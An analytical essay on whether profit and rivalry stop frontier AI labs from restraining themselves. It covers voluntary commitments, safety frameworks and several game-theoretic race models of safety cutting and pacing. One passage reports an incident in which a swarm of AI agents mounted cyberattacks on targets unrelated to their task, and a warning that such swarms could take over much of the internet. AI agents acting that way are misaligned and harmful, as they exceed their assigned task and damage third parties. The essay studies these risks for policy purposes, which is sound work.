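# Profit and competition at frontier AI companies: can the labs restrain themselves, or is law needed?

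## Frontier labs, their money and what self-regulation means

On 30 November 2026, the leaders of three rival companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, called within hours of one another for limits on the AI they build (VandeHei and Allen, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). Anthropic's wanted a law, while the others wanted shared standards or an international pact. Each company could already slow its own work without asking anyone, which raises the question of whether money and rivalry stop it from doing so, and whether a law would work better.

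These companies are frontier labs, meaning they train AI models at or near the most capable level. Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI) also belong to the group, which changes as models improve. Anthropic and OpenAI do little besides AI and rely on customers and investors to fund it. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, and Meta's AI work is part of an advertising business, so both can draw on profits from other businesses.

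### What the labs sell and why a lead pays

The labs mostly sell access to models that run on computers they control. People pay a monthly subscription for a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude. Businesses that use a model in their own software pay by the amount of text it processes. A growing part of the labs' sales comes from agents, systems that carry out long tasks, such as writing a program, with little supervision.

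Much of the expense comes before the first sale. To train a model, a lab runs a vast body of text and other data through a network with billions or more of adjustable values, changing those values repeatedly to improve its predictions. This occupies many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The lab also pays for trial runs beforehand and further training afterwards. Costs have not levelled off. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that more computing power in initial training still makes models better, and that developers had announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres.

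A lab must pay most of this money however many customers it has, and it has to earn it back before rivals catch up and the model's price falls. A business that has built its software around one lab's model can often switch to another's with modest changes to its code, and for hard jobs it has good reason to pay for the best model available. A lab that leads for a few months can therefore charge more during that time and sign up customers who might otherwise have gone elsewhere.

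A lead also helps a lab hire and raise money. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes a handful of companies racing for market share and investors' cash, and notes that Anthropic was winning that race in September 2026 while it prepared to sell shares to the public. A lead may also help a lab get further ahead. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that month in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. He counts this as one of two reasons to slow down. If Amodei is right, the lab with the best model gets its next one sooner, and a three-month lead this year could be longer next year. It could also shrink, since rivals learn from published results and hire each other's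 staff.

### Three forms of self-regulation

Self-regulation means that a company or an industry sets, checks and enforces its own rules. At the frontier labs it usually takes one of three forms.

One form of self-regulation is the voluntary commitment, a promise a company makes openly to a government or the public, with no legal penalty for breaking it. President Trump and six AI companies signed one at the White House on 29 September 2026, covering internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Kanchwala notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that the accord creates no legally binding rules.

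Another form of self-regulation is the safety framework, a document in which a lab says which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic calls its version a Responsible Scaling Policy. The commitments are conditional. For instance, if tests show that a model could give real help to someone making a biological weapon, the lab must have certain safeguards in place before going further. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated frameworks in 2025. They add that most risk management remains voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to require parts of it by law.

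The remaining form of self-regulation is an industry body made up of the companies whose conduct is at issue. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to share safety research and work out common practices, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year.

In practice, the forms of self-regulation overlap. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen technology companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would assess the risks of their models, set thresholds for intolerable risk, and potentially halt development if they could not keep risks below them. This voluntary commitment was, more or less, a promise to write a safety framework and follow it.

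Just after the Seoul summit, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, argued in its newsletter *Voluntary Commitments are Insufficient* that the frameworks are useful but unenforceable, and that very little would make a company keep such a promise once it became expensive. Companies can violate the frameworks without serious repercussions, it said, and the profit motive can wear down safety practices even where intentions are good. A reader with experience of voluntary commitments in other industries replied that this was too simple. A company that drops a public promise looks untrustworthy to regulators and to its own staff. It may also face a claim for deceptive advertising if it advertised the practice, or for misleading shareholders if its shares trade publicly. Large organisations also find it hard to dismantle teams and procedures, and regulators in many industries have later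 written voluntary practices into law.

The point about shareholders is stronger now, because Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 (Ortutay, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Still, the reader's list shows only that a company loses something by breaking a promise. It doesn't show whether that loss is large compared with the benefit of a lead of several months, and a company loses less by reinterpreting a vague promise than by breaking a precise one.

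Outside checks can strengthen self-regulation without a law. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, outside assessors with lasting, employee-like access to the company, and Amodei called on governments to require the same of its competitors. Such evaluators can see whether a lab follows its own rules, but a lab that invited them in voluntarily can presumably also ask them to leave.

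### Where a lab can hold back

"Restraint" covers at least four different things, and the announcements of late 2026 supply examples of most of them.

A lab can hold back in training by starting a new model later or making it smaller. Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve alignment (roughly, how well a model follows its users' intentions and human values) and security against theft. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the delay could grow if the company is dissatisfied with its progress by January.

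A lab can restrain its internal use of new models. It can use a finished model internally long before any customer sees it, including to help design the next one. Anthropic said it would try waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model in this way. According to Nolan, Amodei suggested a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for a law.

Restraint is most visible to the public when a lab holds back a release. Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). A lab can also release a model on schedule but restrict what it does, by training it to refuse certain requests or by adding filters. In 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released new models with additional safeguards after their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices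 develop biological weapons.

Withholding a model from sale is different from delaying its training, and a lab can do the first while still developing AI quickly. It loses revenue, but it can keep using the model to write code and run research, and may widen its technical lead while appearing cautious. A delay in training holds up everything that comes after it. Product safeguards also do nothing about accidents inside the lab, where a model may be working with fewer restrictions and fewer people watching. Assessing a company's claim that it has held back therefore requires knowing what it gave up and whether outsiders could have noticed if it hadn't held back.

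### The argument as three claims

People who think the labs cannot restrain themselves usually offer a single argument. It contains three claims, and each needs its own test:

1. A lab gains more from speed than it bears of the risk.
2. Labs therefore hold back less than they should.
3. Law would do better at an acceptable cost.

The opening claim rests on the idea of an externality, a harm or benefit that falls on people other than the one whose choice causes it. The usual example is a factory whose owner profits while its waste pollutes the water of people downstream. To use invented numbers for AI, suppose a lab can earn an extra $10 billion by releasing a model three months early, but the hurry adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident doing $50 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $50 billion. But a company cannot lose more than it is worth, so a lab worth $1 trillion has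 an expected loss of only $1 billion. The lab can therefore expect to gain $9 billion by hurrying, while the world as a whole, lab included, can expect to lose $40 billion.

Now suppose that the same three months also bring patients, scientists and customers $60 billion of benefit that the lab cannot charge for. The lab's own gains and losses stay the same, but hurrying would now leave the world $20 billion better off, and waiting would do harm. Claim 2 therefore does not follow from claim 1 alone. A lab can bear little of the risk its speed creates and still be going too slowly, if it also receives little of the benefit. Amodei makes the same point when he writes that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits.

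Some of the externalities AI has caused so far have been fairly small. In the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of 2026, a swarm of AI agents mounted cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task. The economic damage was minimal, but Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Amodei heads Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, though he adds that similar, less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic too. Testing claim 1 requires the labs' financial records, which show how much the labs earn by moving fast and who has a say over the money, and economic models of how private gain and public harm combine. The size of the risk is the hardest number to get, and much of the disagreement is about it.

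Claim 2 concerns conduct. The Financial Times opinion column *AI companies are just companies* takes the strictest view, that whenever profit conflicts with a company's internal principles, profit will win every time, up to the limits set by law. The columnist does not regret this, and thinks that profit and the common good align in most cases. One clear case of a lab giving up substantial money for safety would refute the column's claim. A more careful claim is that a lab may sometimes hold back at its own expense, but less than it would if it bore the full cost of the harms and earned the full value of the benefits.

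Rivalry can push that degree up or down. In a race to the bottom, each competitor lowers its standards because the others do or might. If one lab cuts its testing from three months to one, a rival that keeps to three will be late to market every time, and its managers will come under pressure to cut as well. This can happen even when nobody is reckless and every lab would prefer that they all test for three months.

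A race to the top is the opposite process, in which a careful company attracts staff and customers and so pushes rivals to match it. This is Anthropic's stated strategy, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes one way it works. Many recruits join because of some responsible practice. Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was, and "almost without fail", once a few have done so, those companies take more interest in it. He says that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He also grants that commercial competition drives a real race to the bottom, and that his strategy works best for the company in the lead, but being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

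It is a plausible mechanism, and I see no reason to doubt that recruits have this kind of influence.

The essay's evidence for it, however, is Amodei's own recollection, with no count of the practices or companies that changed. It also seems more likely to spread practices that take little effort and are easy to see, such as publishing a risk report, than ones that would delay a competitor by several months.

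Nobody can observe how much care a lab would take if it bore every consequence of its actions, so the evidence that labs take "less than they should" (claim 2) is indirect. Economic models predict when rivals will cut safety and when they will slow down unprompted, and experiments test how people behave in small races. The labs' own promises are a less demanding standard, since a lab that skips a precaution it once called necessary has failed by its own criteria. Compliance scores measure how well labs keep those promises. Cases of labs hurrying, or holding back to their own disadvantage, show how the pressure works, as does testimony from people who were present, though both sides can pick the cases that suit them.

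A reader could accept all of this and still reject claim 3. A legal limit is a duty or prohibition that binds every covered company and that someone outside enforces. It removes the worry that a careful lab will lose out to a careless one in the same country. Amodei wants one for this reason: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." But a law may be badly drafted or reach only some of the competitors. VandeHei and Allen report that David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", in which regulated companies shape the rules to their own advantage, because large labs can absorb costs that small firms cannot. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, says that competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps to prevent a concentration of power.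 A law that weakened competition would put some of those benefits at risk.

Claim 3 can hold even where claim 2 is weak. If most labs were careful enough, a law might still be worth having for the one that wasn't. Karpf also asks who should set the pace, a question that would remain even if every lab chose well. The evidence on claim 3 comes from other industries that tried to regulate themselves, the terms of the available laws, and lobbying records, which show how the companies responded to particular bills. We should compare self-regulation as companies practise it with law as legislatures are likely to write and enforce it, since either one looks good when compared only with the other's failures.

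## Economic models of why competing firms cut safety

A company can take too little care even when it has no rivals, so this section starts with that case and then adds competition.

### One firm and no rival

Economists call a company judgment-proof when it could do more damage than it is worth, because a court could not collect the full sum from it. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed how this weakens the incentive to be careful. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that brings a $100,000 liability the same as one that brings a $30,000 liability.

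Suppose a firm worth $500 billion could cause $10 trillion of harm, and a $10 billion precaution would cut the chance of this from 1% to 0.5%. The precaution lowers society's expected loss by $50 billion (0.5% of $10 trillion), five times what it costs. But the firm can lose no more than it is worth, so its own expected loss falls by just $2.5 billion (0.5% of $500 billion). A firm that cares only about its owners' money would not take the precaution unless it was worth more than $2 trillion. Such a firm may also take up activities it should avoid. In Shavell's example, an electric utility with $100 million of assets builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses.

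These figures assume strict liability, under which the firm pays for any harm it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it skipped precautions the law expected of it. Buying the precaution would then remove the firm's whole expected liability of $5 billion (1% of $500 billion), instead of half of it. That saving is still too small to justify the purchase, but the firm would now buy the precaution once it was worth $1 trillion. Shavell proves in general that the problem is milder under negligence.

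The kind of precaution matters too, as Dari Mattiacci (2003) points out. A precaution that left the chance of an accident at 1% but halved the damage from $10 trillion to $5 trillion would again give society an expected gain of $50 billion. The firm would gain nothing, because either amount would bankrupt it. If this carries over to AI, labs have the least financial reason to spend on containing a disaster that has already begun.

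All of this assumes that someone holds the firm liable for the harm it causes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. Even a rich firm can avoid paying for such harms.

It is less clear how much of the labs' behaviour the judgment-proof problem explains. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, expected it to be the main distortion in the industry but concluded that it wasn't. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company and favours compulsory insurance as a remedy, objects that the standard model assumes a firm cares only about its current assets, and so leaves out future profits and whatever the firm's leaders want besides money. Trout thinks Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would not act much differently if their companies had to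 keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash against an accident.

Measuring a firm by its market value, as the example above does, answers part of this objection, because that value already includes investors' estimate of future profits. Trout's test case is also a $20 billion liability, which the largest companies could pay, whereas none of them could pay $10 trillion. But the point about motives still holds, because a lab's leaders may fear a disaster for its own sake, or want to win for reasons that no fine would change.

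*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) gives the exact condition for a monopolist to release a product at the best time for society. The ratio of the harm to others to the harm the firm pays for must equal the ratio of customers' net gain to the firm's profit. If a firm pays for $500 billion of a $10 trillion harm, others bear the remaining $9.5 trillion, which is 19 times as much. The firm's timing would then be right only if customers had a net gain of $19 for every $1 of profit.

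### Safety research that rivals can use

When there are several firms, each has a reason to let the others pay for research. Suppose five labs could all use the results of a $1 billion safety programme, and those results would be worth $400 million to each lab. The results would be worth $2 billion in total, but no lab would fund the programme alone.

Trout argues that AI safety research is especially prone to underinvestment. The research consists largely of ideas and algorithms, and economists find that these leak to competitors more easily than other assets do. Most of the cost also comes before anyone knows whether an idea works. The shortage should be worst for exploratory work. By contrast, labs have put great effort into refining reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, because it also makes a better product.

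A lab has reason to favour speed over safety research because a few months' head start with a better model brings in customers, while a head start with a method for preventing some rare catastrophe may not. Spillovers alone don't explain this preference, since rivals can learn from a lab's capabilities research as well as its safety research.

### A race in which everyone loses from a disaster

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a model of teams competing to make the first very powerful AI. It has four quantities:

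- *n* is the number of teams.
- *μ* is the capability range. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *μ*, so a large *μ* means that skill matters much more than cutting corners.
- *s* is a team's safety level, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). It is also the chance that the team's AI works without a disaster.
- *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins. At *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

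A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. Winning safely is worth 1 to a team, a rival's safe win is worth 1 − *e*, and a disaster is worth 0 to every team.

Take first the case in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Now let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount, *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* − (1 − *e*)*s*, or *es*, so the team expects to gain *εes*/*μ*. Against that, it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has made its own success less likely by *ε*. This costs it *ε*/*n*. The teams are in equilibrium, meaning that none gains by changing its choice alone, when the gain equals the cost:

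*es*/*μ* = 1/*n*, and therefore *s* = *μ*/(*ne*), up to a maximum of 1.

With *μ* = *e* = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, each chooses 0.2, and the chance rises to 80%. Adding teams increases the risk because each team is less likely to win and so worries less about the disaster it could cause by winning with low safety, while cutting safety improves its chance of winning as much as before.

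The teams in this model would themselves suffer from a disaster, unlike Shavell's firm, which is careless because the losses fall on other people. With two teams, each could expect a payoff of 0.5 if both chose complete safety, but in equilibrium each expects 0.25. Both would be better off if both were careful, but a team that is careful alone mostly improves its rival's chances of winning. The teams choose only once, whereas the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) can speed up or pause as the race goes on.

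In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the race is always safest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. If they know everyone's, a leader with a comfortable margin can take precautions, but one with a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. At *μ* = *e* = 1, the formulas then give a 67% chance of disaster for two teams and 83% for five, and the figures are the same if each team knows only its own capability. When enmity and the capability range are both low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. Adding teams generally raises the danger, but it can lower it if teams know only their own capability and the range is wide, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is then less likely to win.

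Frontier labs can test each other's released models, so they are closer to the model's informed cases than to its uninformed one. In the model, the harm comes from knowing who is ahead. The model does not cover disclosure of accidents or test results, so its result does not justify secrecy about safety.

### Does splitting the industry make it more dangerous?

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

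When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they race to build AGI even though its expected value to them is negative. Suppose, for illustration, that AGI brings a 60% chance of a catastrophe that costs every firm $1 trillion, and otherwise a $1 trillion prize for the firm that built it. A firm certain to win would expect to lose $200 billion, so it would rather nobody built AGI. But if a rival will build it regardless, a firm that stays out expects to lose $600 billion. Entering with an even chance of winning cuts the expected loss to $400 billion, so the firm enters unless doing so would raise the risk of catastrophe above about 73%.

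Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also raises the risk when the number of firms is above the critical number, but lowers it when the number is below, because a firm that values the outcome puts more of the money into safety. According to a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the economists work, the model supports limiting the number of competitors while helping those that remain. A cautious public project could also help by making private firms rush less.

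Bueno de Mesquita adds that firms in such a race may want rules for selfish reasons, since a rule that binds everyone relieves the pressure to keep up. This would explain why a lab's chief executive can ask for limits while investing billions in going faster. That explanation doesn't rule out David Sacks's charge of regulatory capture, since a lab could have both motives.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, reaches a similar result about the number of labs using a different model, in which each new lab adds its own computing power instead of taking a share of a fixed pool. The model covers the period from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, the risk of catastrophe over that period is 53% with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four. Gan fitted the model to reproduce the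 75% figure, which comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the differences between the figures are more informative than their levels.

Polborn (2025), who also co-wrote the AGI paper, had earlier reached the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. In that model, danger appears as soon as there are two competitors, and adding more makes all of them less reckless. The most reckless player alone determines which levels of risk can be an equilibrium. Economic theory therefore gives good reason to think that a second firm adds danger, but much weaker reason to think that a fifth does, so merging five labs into two might do little to reduce the danger.

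The number of labs can also affect safety for a reason unrelated to profit. Trout describes the unilateralist's curse, in which well-meaning actors each judge separately whether something is safe, and a single mistake is enough to cause harm. If each lab has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous model is safe, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 19% with two labs and 41% with five.

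### When rules help and when they get in the way

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, asked when a rule enforcing precautions would leave the competitors better off. Their race lasts many rounds, and in each one a firm plays either SAFE or UNSAFE. SAFE costs money and is slower than UNSAFE. Firms share some income in every round, and the first to finish takes a large prize. A firm that plays UNSAFE may suffer a setback that wipes out its gains, and if others catch it cutting corners, it earns nothing in that round. A firm may always play SAFE, always play UNSAFE, or start with SAFE and then copy its opponent's last move. Firms tend to copy whichever of these strategies has been doing well rather than calculate the best move.

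In a short race the final prize outweighs everything else. If an UNSAFE firm finishes *v* times as fast as a SAFE one, and constant UNSAFE play has a chance *p* of ending in a setback, then two UNSAFE firms earn *v*(1 − *p*) for every 1 that two SAFE firms would earn in the same time. The pair does better playing SAFE when *p* is above 1 − 1/*v*.

Firms' choices depend on a different comparison. Suppose a firm thinks its opponent is equally likely to play SAFE or UNSAFE. If the firm plays SAFE, it gets half the prize against a SAFE opponent and nothing against an UNSAFE one. If it plays UNSAFE, it gets the whole prize against a SAFE opponent and half against an UNSAFE one, and gets it *v* times as fast. Before accounting for setbacks, UNSAFE therefore has 3*v* times the expected payoff of SAFE, so SAFE spreads only when *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*v*). At *v* = 1.5, this threshold is 78%, compared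 with 33% for the earlier one.

| Chance of a setback | What firms come to do | What would pay them best as a group | Effect of enforcing SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | UNSAFE | UNSAFE | Harmful, because they lose the gains from speed |
| 33% to 78% | UNSAFE | SAFE | Helpful |
| Above 78% | SAFE | SAFE | None, since they do it anyway |

In a long race, the income from each round matters more than the distant prize, and firms can be too careful. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) set out the payoffs in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*. If a round brings in 4 units of income, precautions cost 1, and an UNSAFE firm has a 60% chance of getting caught, two SAFE firms earn 1 unit each and two UNSAFE firms earn an average of 1.28 each. The pair would therefore do better with UNSAFE if the chance of a setback were below about 22%. They still settle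 on SAFE, because a SAFE firm takes the whole market whenever its opponent gets caught. Han and colleagues conclude that policy should encourage risk-taking in such cases.

This holds only for the firms' own earnings, because "social welfare" in the model means the average payoff of the players. The model omits harm to anyone outside the race, and even when Han and colleagues let a setback spread, it spreads only to other competitors. If an accident could also kill members of the public, a rule could be worth having at a risk well below 33%. The model shows that the case for a rule depends on the size of the risk and how soon the prize will arrive, both of which are disputed for AI.

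Cimpeanu and colleagues also found that firms chose UNSAFE less often in uneven networks, where a few firms have many competitors and most have few, so there was less need for rules. Spreading the firms over a regular grid made almost no difference. The result for uneven networks probably offers little reassurance about the frontier, where a handful of labs all compete with one another.

### Making the prize smaller

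If firms cut safety because losing is so much worse than winning, narrowing that gap should make them more careful. In 2020 O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, a pledge by AI companies to give away a large share of any extremely large profits. Their aim was mainly fairness, but when Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) added the pledge to Armstrong and colleagues' model in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, they found that it also improves safety.

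The pledge works by reducing effective enmity. If every team promises half its prize to good causes and values those donations as highly as its own winnings, enmity falls by half. Starting from *μ* = *e* = 1, two teams go from a safety level of 0.5 to complete safety, and five teams go from 0.2 to 0.4. Five teams would have to promise 80% to reach complete safety.

Firms may well value the donations less than that. If they count a donation as halfway between winning and a disaster, a promise of half the prize raises two teams' safety only to 0.75. Each team's expected payoff still rises from 0.25 to 0.375, because the drop in risk is worth more to it than the money it gives up. Bova and colleagues find that joining is most attractive when the race is most dangerous, and that firms seldom want to withdraw after learning who is ahead.

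It is hard to get every firm to sign the pledge and then to pay. A firm that stays out benefits from the safer race without owing anything, so Bova and colleagues suggest that the pledge should take effect only once every competitor has joined. A company rich enough to owe the money might also be powerful enough to obstruct the courts. And many investors bought their shares hoping for the same profits that the pledge would give away.

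### Relaxing the assumptions

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only one team can win, but it is unclear whether real AI markets work that way. RAND, the American research institute, describes two views. In one, rivals imitate and invest until an early lead in AGI disappears. In the other, AGI differs from earlier technologies in ways that could make a lead permanent. Besides AI's growing role in building its successors, Choi and colleagues list other advantages for a leader, such as user data and the difficulty of leaving an assistant that has learned one's habits.

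Gan's model allows for prizes between these extremes. In its main version, a lab that is a year ahead of two equal rivals has a 55% chance of the commercial prize, compared with one in three if all are level. When Gan makes timing half as decisive, the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 49%. When timing doesn't affect the prize at all, the risk falls to 12%. A rule that set one pace for all three labs would bring it to 6%. The difference between 12% and 6% arises because each lab counts only its share of the danger it adds. Gan chose the strength of the contest to make labs race as hard as the scenario assumes, so these figures don't measure how hard real labs are racing. They do suggest that the race weakens gradually as the prize becomes less lopsided.

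When releasing first brings only a modest advantage, competing firms can even delay too long. In the two-firm model of Choi and colleagues, each firm can release its AI now or test it privately and release later. If the two systems have similar flaws, the second firm learns from the first one's experience at no cost. Each may then wait for the other, although they would earn more in total if both released now. As the technology becomes more likely to be unsafe, the firms go from releasing too early to waiting too long, until neither would release even if they decided together.

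The economic models also assume that making AI safer always slows development, which is often false. Rinehart (2026) argues in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* that the pressure to release new AI models has created powerful incentives to build better alignment tools. For example, a chatbot that invents facts is less safe and harder to sell, so its maker has good reason to fix it.

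Adding this to the race model sets a minimum level of safety but leaves the incentive to cut corners above that level unchanged. Suppose that teams can reach a safety level of 0.3 without slowing down. Five competing teams would then choose 0.3 instead of 0.2, but two competing teams would stay at 0.5, which is already above the minimum. Better safety methods can also lead labs to move faster. When Gan makes safety research 25% more productive, risk would fall from 75% to 63% if the labs kept their old pace, but they speed up and it falls only to 66%.

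Customers who want safety can counter the pressure to cut it, but mainly for accidents that happen often enough to notice. Trout expects competition to produce much safety work on frequent failures, because unreliable products put off buyers such as banks. He expects very little on rare catastrophes, because customers can't tell which lab has made one less likely. As evidence, Trout cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted society to give safety research more priority. Fewer of them chose "much more" when the examples included everyday problems such as biased decisions. This fits the argument, but the survey measures experts' opinions, not labs' spending.

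The race model of Han and colleagues suggests a further limit on what customers can do. The chance that customers catch an UNSAFE firm is crucial in a long race, but it appears in neither of the two thresholds for a short race. A firm that expects to win an enormous prize soon can afford to lose a few rounds of sales.

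## Economic models of when rivals slow down without a law

In Armstrong and colleagues' model of the race, each team chooses its safety level once. Real labs watch one another for years and can change speed at any time. This gives each lab another reason to hold back, because if it speeds up, its rivals may notice and speed up too.

By July 2026, American AI developers were converging on the view that progress might soon have to slow but that no lab could risk slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In models published that autumn, Fudenberg and Koh find that profit-seeking rivals can hold each other back if the danger they share is large enough, while Gan finds that one lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule for every lab.

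### Two firms that can see each other

Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two firms. At every moment each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (a full race), and its capability is the sum of its progress so far. A safety threshold also rises as alignment research and public institutions improve, but at a fixed speed *g* below 1. No disaster can happen while both firms' capabilities are at or below this threshold. Once the more capable firm passes it, both firms face a hazard, which is the chance of a disaster per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, whichever firm caused it.

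A firm with capability *A*ᵢ, whose rival has capability *A*ⱼ, earns profit at the rate

exp(*αA*ᵢ − *βA*ⱼ), where *α* > *β* > 0.

A firm's own progress raises its profit at the rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers that profit at the rate *β*. If both firms race, each firm's profit grows at the rate *α* − *β*. Each firm cares only about its profit, and discounts future profit at a rate *r*.

Suppose the firms start level, exactly at the safety threshold. One possibility is pacing, which means slowing the growth of capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. Here both firms advance at speed *g*. Their profits grow at *g*(*α* − *β*) with no risk of disaster, so for each unit of current profit the future is worth 1/(*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*)). If they both race forever instead, profits grow faster but a hazard *λ* hangs over them, which reduces the value of the future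 just as a higher discount rate would. Racing is therefore worth 1/(*r* − (*α* − *β*) + *λ*). Pacing is worth at least as much when

*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*) ≤ *r* − (*α* − *β*) + *λ*, which simplifies to *λ* ≥ (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*).

The right-hand side is the profit growth that the firms give up by pacing. Suppose *r* = 0.15, *α* − *β* = 0.1 and *g* = 0.5, with time in years. Pacing is then worth 10 times current annual profit, and racing is worth 1/(0.05 + *λ*) times current annual profit. The two are worth the same when *λ* = 0.05, or roughly a 5% chance of disaster each year. When *λ* = 0.1, racing is worth only 6.7 times current annual profit.

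The hazard may also rise as the firms get further ahead of safety. The same condition then applies to the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth as much as it is under the rising hazard.

The firms cannot sustain pacing through any promise to each other when the effective hazard is below this cutoff. A firm that races from a tie never falls behind, so it faces the same danger as if both were racing. It also earns at least as much, because a slower rival takes less of its profit. Each firm can therefore guarantee itself at least the value it would get if both raced, whatever the other does.

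### When both racing and pacing are possible

Above the cutoff, both firms would rather pace, but they may still end up racing. Let *α* = 0.3 and *β* = 0.2 in the example, with a hazard of 10%, and suppose one firm is slightly ahead of a rival that will race whatever happens. If the leader slows to the speed of safety, it removes the hazard for as long as it stays in front. But its profit grows more slowly, while the rival's progress keeps reducing it. Even if the rival never caught up, slowing would be worth only 5 times current profit, compared with 6.7 times for racing, so the leader races too.

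Slowing down in front of such a rival pays only when the hazard is above (1 − *g*)*α*, which is 15% in the example. This gives three regions:

| Effective hazard | In the example | What can be an equilibrium from a tie at the safety threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Below 5% a year | Racing only |
| Between the two cutoffs | 5% to 15% a year | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Above 15% a year | Pacing only |

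In the middle region, each firm wants to race if its rival will race and to pace if its rival will pace. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. Firms in the middle region lack assurance about each other. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, described something like this at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, he answered "I think so" (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026, *Racing to Ruin*). Amodei agreed that this would be better, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

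The firms can sustain pacing by threatening that if either stops pacing, both will race forever. The threat is credible in the middle region because racing is the best response to a rival that races. The firms can also pace without a threat. In the main version of the model, a leader close enough to the safety threshold slows down and lets its rival catch up, because a rival that has drawn level will also pace. Both then continue at the speed of safety.

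Faster progress in safety makes restraint easier, because pacing then sacrifices less growth. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs in the example fall from 5% and 15% to 2% and 6%.

Whether rivals slow down also depends on how far ahead of safety they already are. If both firms are well ahead, as frontier labs may be now, their existing systems remain dangerous during a pause, so they must weigh a safe future against years of waiting under that hazard. With a hazard of 10% in the example, they would pause if safety needed less than about 3.2 years to catch up and race if it needed longer, even though the danger was just as great. If labs delay, the gap may therefore grow until they no longer have a reason to slow down.

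Rivals can sometimes sustain a form of cooperation that is more profitable than pacing but less safe. With the numbers above, there is also an equilibrium in which the firms take turns developing beyond the safety threshold. Both earn more than they would by pacing, but the risk of disaster returns.

### Hidden models and late news

A firm can respond only to what it sees, and labs use new models internally before releasing them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* represents this as a fixed lag between developing a capability and deploying it. During the lag, a firm that has promised to limit its pace can race in secret. By the time its rival finds out and starts racing too, the first firm has a lead the rival can't close and earns higher profits until a disaster happens.

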